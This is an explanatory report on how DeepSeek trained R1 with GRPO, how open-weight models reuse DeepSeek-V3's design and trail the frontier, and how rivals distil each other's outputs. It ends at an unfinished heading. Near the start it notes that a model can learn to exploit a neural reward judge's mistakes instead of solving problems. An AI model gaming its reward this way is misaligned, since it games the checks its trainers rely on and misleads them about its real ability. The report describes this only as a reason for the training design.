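For a mathematics problem, the program compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the code on a set of tests. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It also did not use a second neural network to judge these answers, because a model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes instead of solving the problem.

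In each round of training, the model tries a problem many times, the program marks the attempts, and the algorithm makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to write out good reasoning for the model to imitate.

DeepSeek called the result of this first experiment R1-Zero. During training, its average accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it more often went back to check or revise earlier steps. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

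R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the team first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. It then used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and trained the base model on the whole set. Finally, the team used another round of reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning.

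### How GRPO compares answers within a group

A reward of 1 doesn't show how much the model should learn from an answer. A correct answer is much more informative on a problem the model usually fails than on an easy one. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, handles this by training a second network to predict the reward. That network is usually about as large as the main model. Predicting the reward is also hard, because a long chain of thought may later reverse what its first half suggested.

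DeepSeek used an algorithm it had introduced earlier in 2024, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which needs no second network. The model writes a group of *n* answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer with the others. If answer *i* gets reward *r*ᵢ, its *advantage* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group vary.

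Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.58. Training therefore pushes strongly towards the correct answer and weakly away from each of the others. If three of the four are correct, each correct answer gets about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73, because the rarer outcome in the group always has more weight per answer.

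If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The starting model therefore matters a great deal. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem will get at least one of 16 attempts right about 93% of the time, but a model with a 1% chance will do so only about 15% of the time. Epoch AI thought that most of the difficulty in building R1 was getting a strong, cheap base model.

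Two further parts of GRPO keep training stable. The algorithm multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, and it caps that ratio to limit how far one batch can move the model. It also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 512 answers to 32 questions.

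A competitor that didn't know about GRPO could probably have built a similar model with PPO, using more memory and more trial runs. When Guo and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close to it after careful tuning.

### How close R1 came to o1, and at what cost

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China. These are some of the results:

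| Test | What it covers | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | School mathematics competition | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
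| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 47.0% | 30.1% |

Epoch AI compared o1 and R1 on 11 shared results, and o1 was ahead on six. Two of those six come from the same Codeforces contests, scored in different ways, so counting them once leaves the models tied at five each. Epoch AI still expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because developers tend to publish favorable scores for their own models. R1 trailed o1 most in recalling facts, which depends heavily on the base model and improves little with reasoning training.

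R1 came out four months after OpenAI first announced o1. Lockwood notes in *DeepSeek R1* that it came only one month after the version of o1 in the comparison. Neither figure is the true lag between the two companies, since OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

DeepSeek was one of several developers that followed o1 with reasoning models within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). *Keeping up with the GPTs* also mentions a rumour, which its author found plausible, that Anthropic rebuilt the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. DeepSeek denied having copied OpenAI's reasoning examples. One of the referees of its paper said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that other labs' replications suggest the method works without those examples.

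Guo and colleagues report that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 hours of chip time, worth $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training V3 cost about $5.3 million, roughly 18 times as much. Both figures leave out salaries and earlier experiments. In 2020, a developer trying to match GPT-3 had to spend millions of dollars on a model of that scale before it could learn whether the attempt had worked. By late 2024, DeepSeek already had its base model and could try the new kind of training on a smaller model first.

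The comparison can't isolate the effect of secrecy, because far more companies could train large models in 2024 than in 2020, and they could use tools that others had shared over the years. But it does show that rivals can quickly match a developer that withholds its method, if the method is cheap to add to something they already own.

### How much compute each model took

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵. These totals include the base models, so the tenfold difference is mostly between DeepSeek-V3 and the model underneath o1. It is very weak evidence of how much compute either company used to teach its model to reason.

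R1's total is the more reliable. DeepSeek published the size of V3 and of its training data, which imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training. Epoch AI added about 6 × 10²³ for the main round of reinforcement learning, but it had to guess how many answers DeepSeek used per step, and it guessed far too many. DeepSeek later reported 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero. Even at the chips' theoretical top speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is only about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, and real training runs far below top speed. Correcting the estimate hardly changes R1's total, because pre-training accounts for most of it.

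Epoch AI calls its compute figure for o1 a "speculative guesstimate". The figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for the later training. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's compute either, so Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* infers it from test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The same list gives no number for o1 and marks it "Speculative", a label that Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* applies to figures that could be 30 times too high or too low.

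There is no independent estimate of the compute used for o1's reasoning training alone. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that Epoch AI approached this question by looking at similar models such as R1. An estimate based on R1 can't show whether OpenAI or DeepSeek trained more efficiently.

### The effect of knowing that a thing can be done

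OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed every competitor that the approach worked, though it didn't explain how to reproduce it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that many people thought out of reach until Roger Bannister broke it in 1954. Once one developer succeeds, others realise that they can too and put serious effort into it.

Its other example is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein and that far outperformed its competitors in a 2020 contest. DeepMind had revealed only the broad outline of the design. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar system called RoseTTAFold, and the team's paper appeared on the same day in July 2021 as DeepMind's full account. On a measure of how well the predicted shapes matched the real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch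 AI estimates that the academics used roughly half as much compute. They came close without the details, but the details apparently helped, since Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 also used its compute more efficiently.

A demonstration makes followers more willing to try the same thing, even when it reveals nothing about the method. Suppose a project costs $10 million and success would be worth $40 million. With a 10% chance of success, the expected payoff is $4 million, and a sensible manager turns the project down. If a rival's success raises the manager's estimate to 50%, the expected payoff is $20 million and the manager approves it. The follower also gains a target score, and if it falls short, it knows the task is still possible.

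Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward work on large language models at both Google and DeepMind by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, said that GPT-3 had given DeepMind an "organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found it impressive as engineering but not surprising. Public interest in GPT-3 stayed low for about seven weeks after the paper appeared, then rose sharply when early users posted examples of it writing code.

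This effect is hard to separate from hints and independent discovery. OpenAI told its rivals that o1 relied on reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, which ruled out many other possibilities. DeepSeek was also already applying GRPO to mathematics before o1 appeared, and might have reached R1 somewhat later without an example to follow. The four-month interval is therefore an upper limit on how long DeepSeek needed after seeing o1, but it doesn't measure how much time seeing o1 saved.

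In all three cases, the developers announced their results. A company that sells access to an advance can hide the method but not the fact that it works. A company that uses an advance only for its own research can hide both, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year. Rivals would then not know to redirect their efforts, which is closer to the situation Yudkowsky had in mind than what happened with GPT-3 or o1.

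### Why rebuilding an advance may not close the gap

DeepSeek caught up with o1, but according to The Decoder, OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, came four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute for reasoning training. Matching the leader's previous model reduces a follower's lag in time only if the follower does it faster than the leader produces its next model.

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that copying innovations is unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even if such a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still have to do a new training run, and if that took three months, the leader would have three more months to improve.

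The follower usually has to experiment first as well. MiniMax and Zhipu AI can study what the leaders have done, but they still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If copying removed the need for research, experiments should take up only a small share of their compute. They may be using the experiments to test new ideas of their own, so the figures don't measure how much compute goes into rebuilding.

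Knowledge also flows towards the leaders. OpenAI's researchers can read DeepSeek's papers, and DeepSeek described R1's training in much more detail than OpenAI had described o1's. By submitting the R1 paper to peer review, DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed it, told Science News for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. When both sides adopt an improvement, the biggest spender stays in front. Some improvements, such as the transformer, widen its advantage because they bring larger gains at larger scale.

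As a rough measure of these spillovers, Epoch AI cites an economics study which found that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value isn't AI capability, and Epoch AI offers the comparison only as a hint that spillovers are real but too small to offset a tenfold handicap. It says a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could be an exception, but notes that OpenAI, which made that one, is among the richest developers.

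The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show followers falling years behind. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in open-weight models' cyberattack skills. That is as long as DeepSeek took to match o1, or somewhat longer, and much shorter than the wait for a reproduction of GPT-3. The lag concerns a level of skill, however, not the time needed to rebuild any one method. But Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI identifies as the head of Zhipu AI, said the overall gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

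## DeepSeek-V3 and other open-weight models: reuse of a published design, and the lag behind the frontier

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024 with its weights and a long technical report. Other developers could run the model or train a new one to the same design. Several trained their own, and the design has enough distinctive dimensions to be recognisable in their models.

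### How DeepSeek-V3 saves computation and memory

V3 is a transformer with 671 billion weights, but it uses only 37 billion of them on each *token* (a word or part of a word). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two main ideas behind its efficiency. DeepSeek had already tried both in its previous model.

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A *mixture of experts* replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token.

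If *u* is the list of numbers that represents a token, the layer computes

*h* = *u* + *S*(*u*) + *g*₁*E*₁(*u*) + … + *g*₈*E*₈(*u*),

where *S* is the shared expert and *E*₁ to *E*₈ are the chosen ones. The router scores every expert between 0 and 1 for how well it suits the token, keeps the eight highest scores and divides each by their sum to get the shares *g*. With only two chosen experts, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 would give shares of 0.6 and 0.4.

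The other 248 experts are not used for that token, which greatly reduces the computation needed for training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 37 billion active weights imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 671 billion weights for every token would have taken 18 times as many. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and V3's base model beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek ran. The chips running V3 still have to hold all its weights in memory.

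Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, so the others get little training and the chips that hold them sit idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustable bonus to each expert's score when the router chooses between them. After every training step, it lowers the bonus of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones. In a trial on a model with 229 billion weights, the model scored 74.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with this method and 70.7% with the penalty, though it did about a point worse on one test of general knowledge. DeepSeek published these results, so other developers can use them without repeating the trial.

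The second idea, *multi-head latent attention*, compresses the model's working memory. For every earlier token, a transformer stores keys, which are used to determine whether the token is relevant, and values, which hold the information to pass on. V3 has 128 attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. With 128 numbers for each key and each value, ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 uses a learned matrix to compress these to 512 numbers, and other learned matrices to recover the keys and values when needed. It stores another 64 numbers for the token's position, which brings the total to 576, 57 times fewer than ordinary attention. At two bytes per number, the working memory for a 128,000-token text takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of 512.

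DeepSeek itself built on others' published work. Google researchers had introduced the transformer and done much of the early work on large mixtures of experts.

### Where the design went next

The clearest case of reuse is Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, seven months after V3. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's and lists the differences. Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2025, also shares many of V3's dimensions.

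| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 675 billion |
| Active weights per token | 37 billion | 33 billion | 41 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Numbers representing a token | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 | 128 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Width of each expert | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
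| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 128 |

Moonshot changed parts of the design based on its own experiments. It found that choosing 8 experts from 384 reaches a given quality with about 13% less training compute than V3's ratio of 8 from 256. Doubling the attention heads from 64 to 128 improved the training measure by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but increased the computation needed to run the model on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%.

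Moonshot also replaced the training algorithm with Muon, which lets a model learn more from each token. In a trial run, Muon pushed some attention scores above 1,000, which can wreck training. Borrowing the design had saved Moonshot a lot of exploration, but its latent attention ruled out a standard remedy, because the model never stores the full keys. Moonshot therefore wrote its own fix, which shrinks the responsible weights whenever a score passes 100, and trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its error.

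Moonshot AI had already used a similar architecture before K2, in a model called Moonlight, according to the company's launch post *Kimi K2*. Specifications collected by the research firm SemiAnalysis show that the later K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 models kept latent attention and 384 experts.

The evidence that Mistral Large 3 reuses V3's design comes from its specifications, because there is no open acknowledgement like Moonshot's. ApX's specification sheet gives Large 3 the same layer count, width and number of heads as V3, and the same 512-number compressed memory. Its experts are twice as wide and half as many, so their combined size is the same. According to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* (2025), the part of the model that handles language has 673 billion weights, with 39 billion active. Making V3's shared expert twice as wide would add about 2.5 billion weights to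 both its total and active counts, which accounts for almost all of the difference between the two models. Two teams would be very unlikely to arrive at all these numbers independently. If Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* is accurate, Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips and didn't copy V3's weights.

Similar weight counts alone are much weaker evidence that a model reuses DeepSeek-V3's design. South Korea's A.X K2, which the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) presents as part of a national effort to build AI at home, has 688 billion weights, of which 33 billion are active, but many different designs could have those totals.

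Outsiders have also reused V3's weights directly. By June 2025 DeepSeek had released six models with the V3 architecture. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes how to build new "Chimera" models by combining the weights of existing ones. This takes far less computation than training, but it works only because the parent models have the same design and a common origin.

By 2026 Moonshot had replaced much of what it borrowed from DeepSeek. In its Kimi K3 model, 69 of the 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of a record for every token. The other 24 still use a form of DeepSeek's latent attention, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Moonshot had found that three Kimi Delta layers for every latent-attention layer worked best, and K3 has almost exactly that ratio. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of very small models, traces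 Kimi Delta Attention to an earlier published method, Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba also uses in its Qwen3-Next design.

Lambert (2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*) thinks this habit of building on one another's published ideas helps Chinese labs settle on standards and spread breakthroughs faster. Researchers in Silicon Valley also share secrets, he writes, but privately, in conversations with friends at other companies. The pattern he describes in China resembles the convergence that Hanson predicted in 2008 for commercial AI.

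### Shared code

A published design is easier to adopt when the software for it already exists. Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, a free library that Facebook (now Meta) started. The programmer describes the layers, and PyTorch calculates how to adjust the weights and runs the model on the chips. If one group publishes a new kind of layer as PyTorch code, another group can often try it by changing a few lines.

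FlashAttention took rare skill to write, but most developers can use it just by updating a software library. Ordinary attention code compares every token with every other one and writes the scores to the chip's main memory, so a text of 8,000 tokens produces up to 64 million scores per head. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published FlashAttention, which works through the scores in small blocks. Each block fits in a much faster memory on the chip, and the program keeps running totals, so it never has to store all the scores. The results are the same apart from rounding, so developers can switch without retraining their models. The PyTorch 2.0 library, released in March 2023, included FlashAttention in its standard attention function.

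Moonshot helped to prepare the software for K3 in the same way, working with hosting companies and the maintainers of open-source tools before it released the weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Research notes on the release, also titled *Kimi K3*, list six code repositories with permissive licences, including the attention code, a library for spreading experts over many chips, and the system of isolated virtual machines in which K3 practised tasks during training. The weights have a more restrictive licence.

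Existing tools also make it easier to adopt a design similar to those already in use. A developer that keeps V3's attention mechanism can use code that others have written and tested, while one with an equally good but unfamiliar design has to write its own. This may be one reason Mistral's dimensions match V3's so closely.

The leading closed developers rarely publish their architectures, so it is harder to find out what they take from open ones. The open-source library Tokamax includes code for running Moonshot's new attention on Google's TPU chips, and *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) uses that code as a baseline for a faster version. The method has therefore reached the software for Google's hardware, but this doesn't show that Google's Gemini models use it. Lambert gives a broader reason to expect such borrowing. When Meta's Llama was the best open model, researchers in both the United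 States and China used it for their experiments, and their findings, which closed developers could also read, influenced later models. Alibaba's Qwen has since taken over that role.

### Reading a lag off an index

Measuring how far open-weight models lag in time requires a common scale for models from different years. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index provides one by combining each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score.

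Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. The closed frontier therefore passed K2.6's level five months before K2.6 came out. Counting from GPT-5's release would give a misleading lag of more than eight months, because GPT-5's level was still close to the best available until November.

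When K2.6 appeared, the best closed model on the index was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.7 points, a capability gap of about 6 points. Three days later GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, which widened the gap to almost 8 points but lengthened the time lag by only three days.

Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it found an average lag of four months for the year so far, and a gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). Epoch AI makes this comparison for every day of the period, including the days between open releases, when the lag grows.

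The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI randomly resamples its test results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. For example, if K2.6 counted as level with every closed model released before February 2026, its lag at release would be about two and a half months instead of five. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

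The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the first average covers almost three years and the second covers five months. The gaps in points are even harder to compare, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as new results come in. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the gap at about 7 points, which it compared to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 version of the scale, those two models are less than 3 points apart.

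### Why other measurements disagree

Other analyses measure the lag with different tests and rules. One from 2026 uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have unpublished questions. It sets score levels on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open model reaching it. For example, DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the levels that o1-preview, the first public version of o1, had reached, 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis and measures the lag only for open models that set a new record among open models.

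| Measurement | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 with the stricter rule) |
| 17 benchmarks, public ones only | 2026 | 4–6 |
| 17 benchmarks, private ones only | 2026 | 8–10 |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| AISI, cyberattack skills | mid-2026 | 4–7 |

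Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that in September 2026 open models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. It reports that in October the best open-weight model on an index of cyber capabilities, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The difference between results on private and public benchmarks probably comes largely from developers tuning their models to known tests. A developer that trains on tasks closely resembling a public benchmark, or fails to remove its questions from the training data, can get a score that overstates what the model can do elsewhere. Epoch AI thinks open developers may do this more aggressively than closed ones, and warns that its own index may therefore understate the gap. Even private tests use the kinds of tasks that developers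 train for, so the lag in everyday work could be even longer.

But some of the difference may be an artefact. People who run private benchmarks often send open models to outside hosting companies to keep the questions away from the models' developers, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early result. The lag could also look too long because OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, and another has been partly exposed to companies through their own services.

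Unreleased frontier models make the true lag longer than the public one, which Epoch AI's index measures using only models with enough public results. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 218 days passed between the end of training for OpenAI's GPT-4 and its release. It estimates 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the later release of Fable 5, assuming that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026. Adding such a delay to the public lag would overstate the true lag, because open developers also take time to release models after training them.

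The choice of benchmarks affects the measured lag as much as the choice of rule does. On the tests that DeepSeek and OpenAI both reported, R1 roughly matched o1 after four months. Cloutier and colleagues combined a different set of tests, including one of very obscure expert questions, and found R1 about 12 points behind on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. On their measure, open models caught up after 8.5 months, when DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025.

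Cloutier and colleagues argue that each benchmark is useful only for the period it was designed for, so they divide recent history into three eras and use different tests for each. They find that in each new era, open models take about half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began it. The latest era began with models that can carry out long tasks on a computer. In that era, the open model K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and another open model, GLM-5.2, passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Three eras are very few to infer a trend from, and the authors chose the models and tests partly by taste.

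The analyses also disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The study of 17 benchmarks finds that the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. On yaroslavvb's chart, it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. Part of the difference arises because yaroslavvb measures an open model on its release day, when the lag has just dropped. Lambert thought in February 2026 that the lag was holding steady at around six months, and that a lasting lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. He had expected the leading American labs to pull further ahead because they spend much more.

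Since 2023, these measurements have put the lag at months rather than years, and there is no agreement that it is growing. That counts against a compounding lead at the public frontier so far. But the capability gap may still have grown, and none of these figures shows how long followers would need if the leaders stopped publishing, stopped selling access, or did both.

The lag also doesn't measure price or how dangerous a capability is. In AISI's tests, one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models. But according to Epoch AI, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working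 attacks before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack.

### The open models of late 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active, and selects 16 of 896 experts. SemiAnalysis reports Moonshot's estimate that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. Within hours of launch, K3 led a coding leaderboard on which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it was the first open model to beat every closed one there.

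K3 also scores higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the combined tests of Cloutier and colleagues, but they prefer Fable for their daily work. They say that Anthropic has built better products around its model and that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. K3's best results do not show that the lag had fallen to zero, and three months later Epoch AI put the lag in cyber at six to seven months.

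Anyone may download K3's weights, but its size means that mostly companies and well-funded laboratories can run them, so it is open in a narrower sense than earlier models. Even at half a byte per weight, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which is more than the combined memory of eight H200 chips. Mistral Large 3 fits on a single machine with eight of those chips.

Developers in other countries have also kept releasing large models. In August 2026 the *A.X K2 Technical Report* compared South Korea's A.X K2 with leading open-weight models and put it ahead on tests of mathematics, Korean-language understanding and tool use. Mistral deprecated Large 3 on 31 October 2026, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) now directs users to a successor, Mistral Large 4.

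### What could end the supply

A developer that has released open-weight models can keep its next one closed. Meta's Llama models were the leading open-weight models for years, and Meta released and described them more fully than most of its rivals did theirs. But Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, Meta's April 2026 model, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba has made a similar change. It still releases smaller Qwen models, but offers stronger ones, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a service.

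Developers have commercial reasons to make this change. Training a large model is expensive, and once the weights are public, other companies can sell access to it. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Lambert adds that the field is so crowded that only a few open models attract many users, and he expects many smaller developers to turn to niches or other business plans. A restrictive licence like K3's lets a developer publish the weights and still limit their commercial use.

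Developers have more reason to keep a model closed as it gets better. A follower gains users, reputation and outside improvements by giving away a model that few people would have paid for. A developer at the frontier gives up much more revenue by doing so, because it could charge the highest prices for its model. Developers may therefore be most likely to release open models when they are a few months behind the frontier, and least likely when they reach it.

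Governments could also restrict releases, and the case for limits gets stronger as cyber capabilities improve. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the argument that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly, because attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals. It also reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks does not currently cover open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and 21 other companies published a letter in July 2026 urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely.

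Open developers also depend on a supply of chips they don't control. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it ran short of compute. Part of open developers' progress may also come from training on the outputs of closed models, a practice the owners of those models are trying to prevent.

So far, when one developer has stopped releasing its best models openly, others have filled the gap. When Meta pulled back, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu AI and Alibaba had already taken the lead among open models. If they all stopped too, the existing weights and papers would remain available, and developers could still build on V3's design. But outside developers would get no newer finished models, and the best open model would fall another month behind for every month the frontier kept advancing.

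## Training on a rival's outputs: the distillation dispute of 2025 and 2026

A developer that keeps its weights secret still sells its model's answers, and a competitor can train on them. Since early 2025, American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing this. By September 2026, three US security agencies were calling it the core of the Chinese companies' AI development. If the agencies are right, followers stay within months of the frontier largely because they have access to the leaders' models, which the leaders could try to cut off.

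### How a model learns from another model's answers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), training reduces the error

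*L* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

where the sum runs over every token the models know. The error is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Suppose the text so far is "The film was", and the teacher gives "good" 50%, "great" 30% and "dull" 20%. A student that sees these numbers learns from a single example how likely each word is. A rival's customers usually see only the finished text. If the text continues with "good", the student's error is −log *q*("good"), and the student learns nothing about how the teacher rated "great" compared with "dull". Averaged over many samples of the teacher's writing, this error equals *L*, so a student can learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs many more examples.

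Almost everyone in the dispute uses the word "distillation", though Epoch AI considers it an inaccurate name for training on text alone. A developer collects questions and sends them to a stronger model. The developer discards the bad answers, using a program to check mathematics and code and often another model to grade answers on other subjects. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token.

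Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a small case of distillation in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could end up waiting for others' breakthroughs.

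### What R1 passed on to smaller models

DeepSeek provided the best public measurements by distilling its own reasoning model, R1. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. Epoch AI puts this at around 4 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. The table shows the distilled models' scores on three tests that DeepSeek also used to compare R1 with o1, two in mathematics (AIME and MATH) and one in science (GPQA).

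| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model scores within 10 points of R1 on every test. It has almost as many active weights as R1, but its total is only about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion. This may be why it trails R1 most on the science questions, which depend more on stored knowledge.

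Scores fall faster with student size on some tests than on others, so MATH results alone would overstate how much distillation preserved. The 7-billion-weight student reaches 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% on AIME and GPQA. The smallest student still solves most of the MATH problems, but on GPQA it scores less than 9 points above the 25% expected from random guessing.

The Qwen models could already solve some of these problems before they were trained on R1's answers, so that training accounts for only part of the score. The companies in the dispute also train much larger student models, such as Kimi K3, so model size is unlikely to be the limit.

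### From OpenAI's complaint to the agencies' advisory

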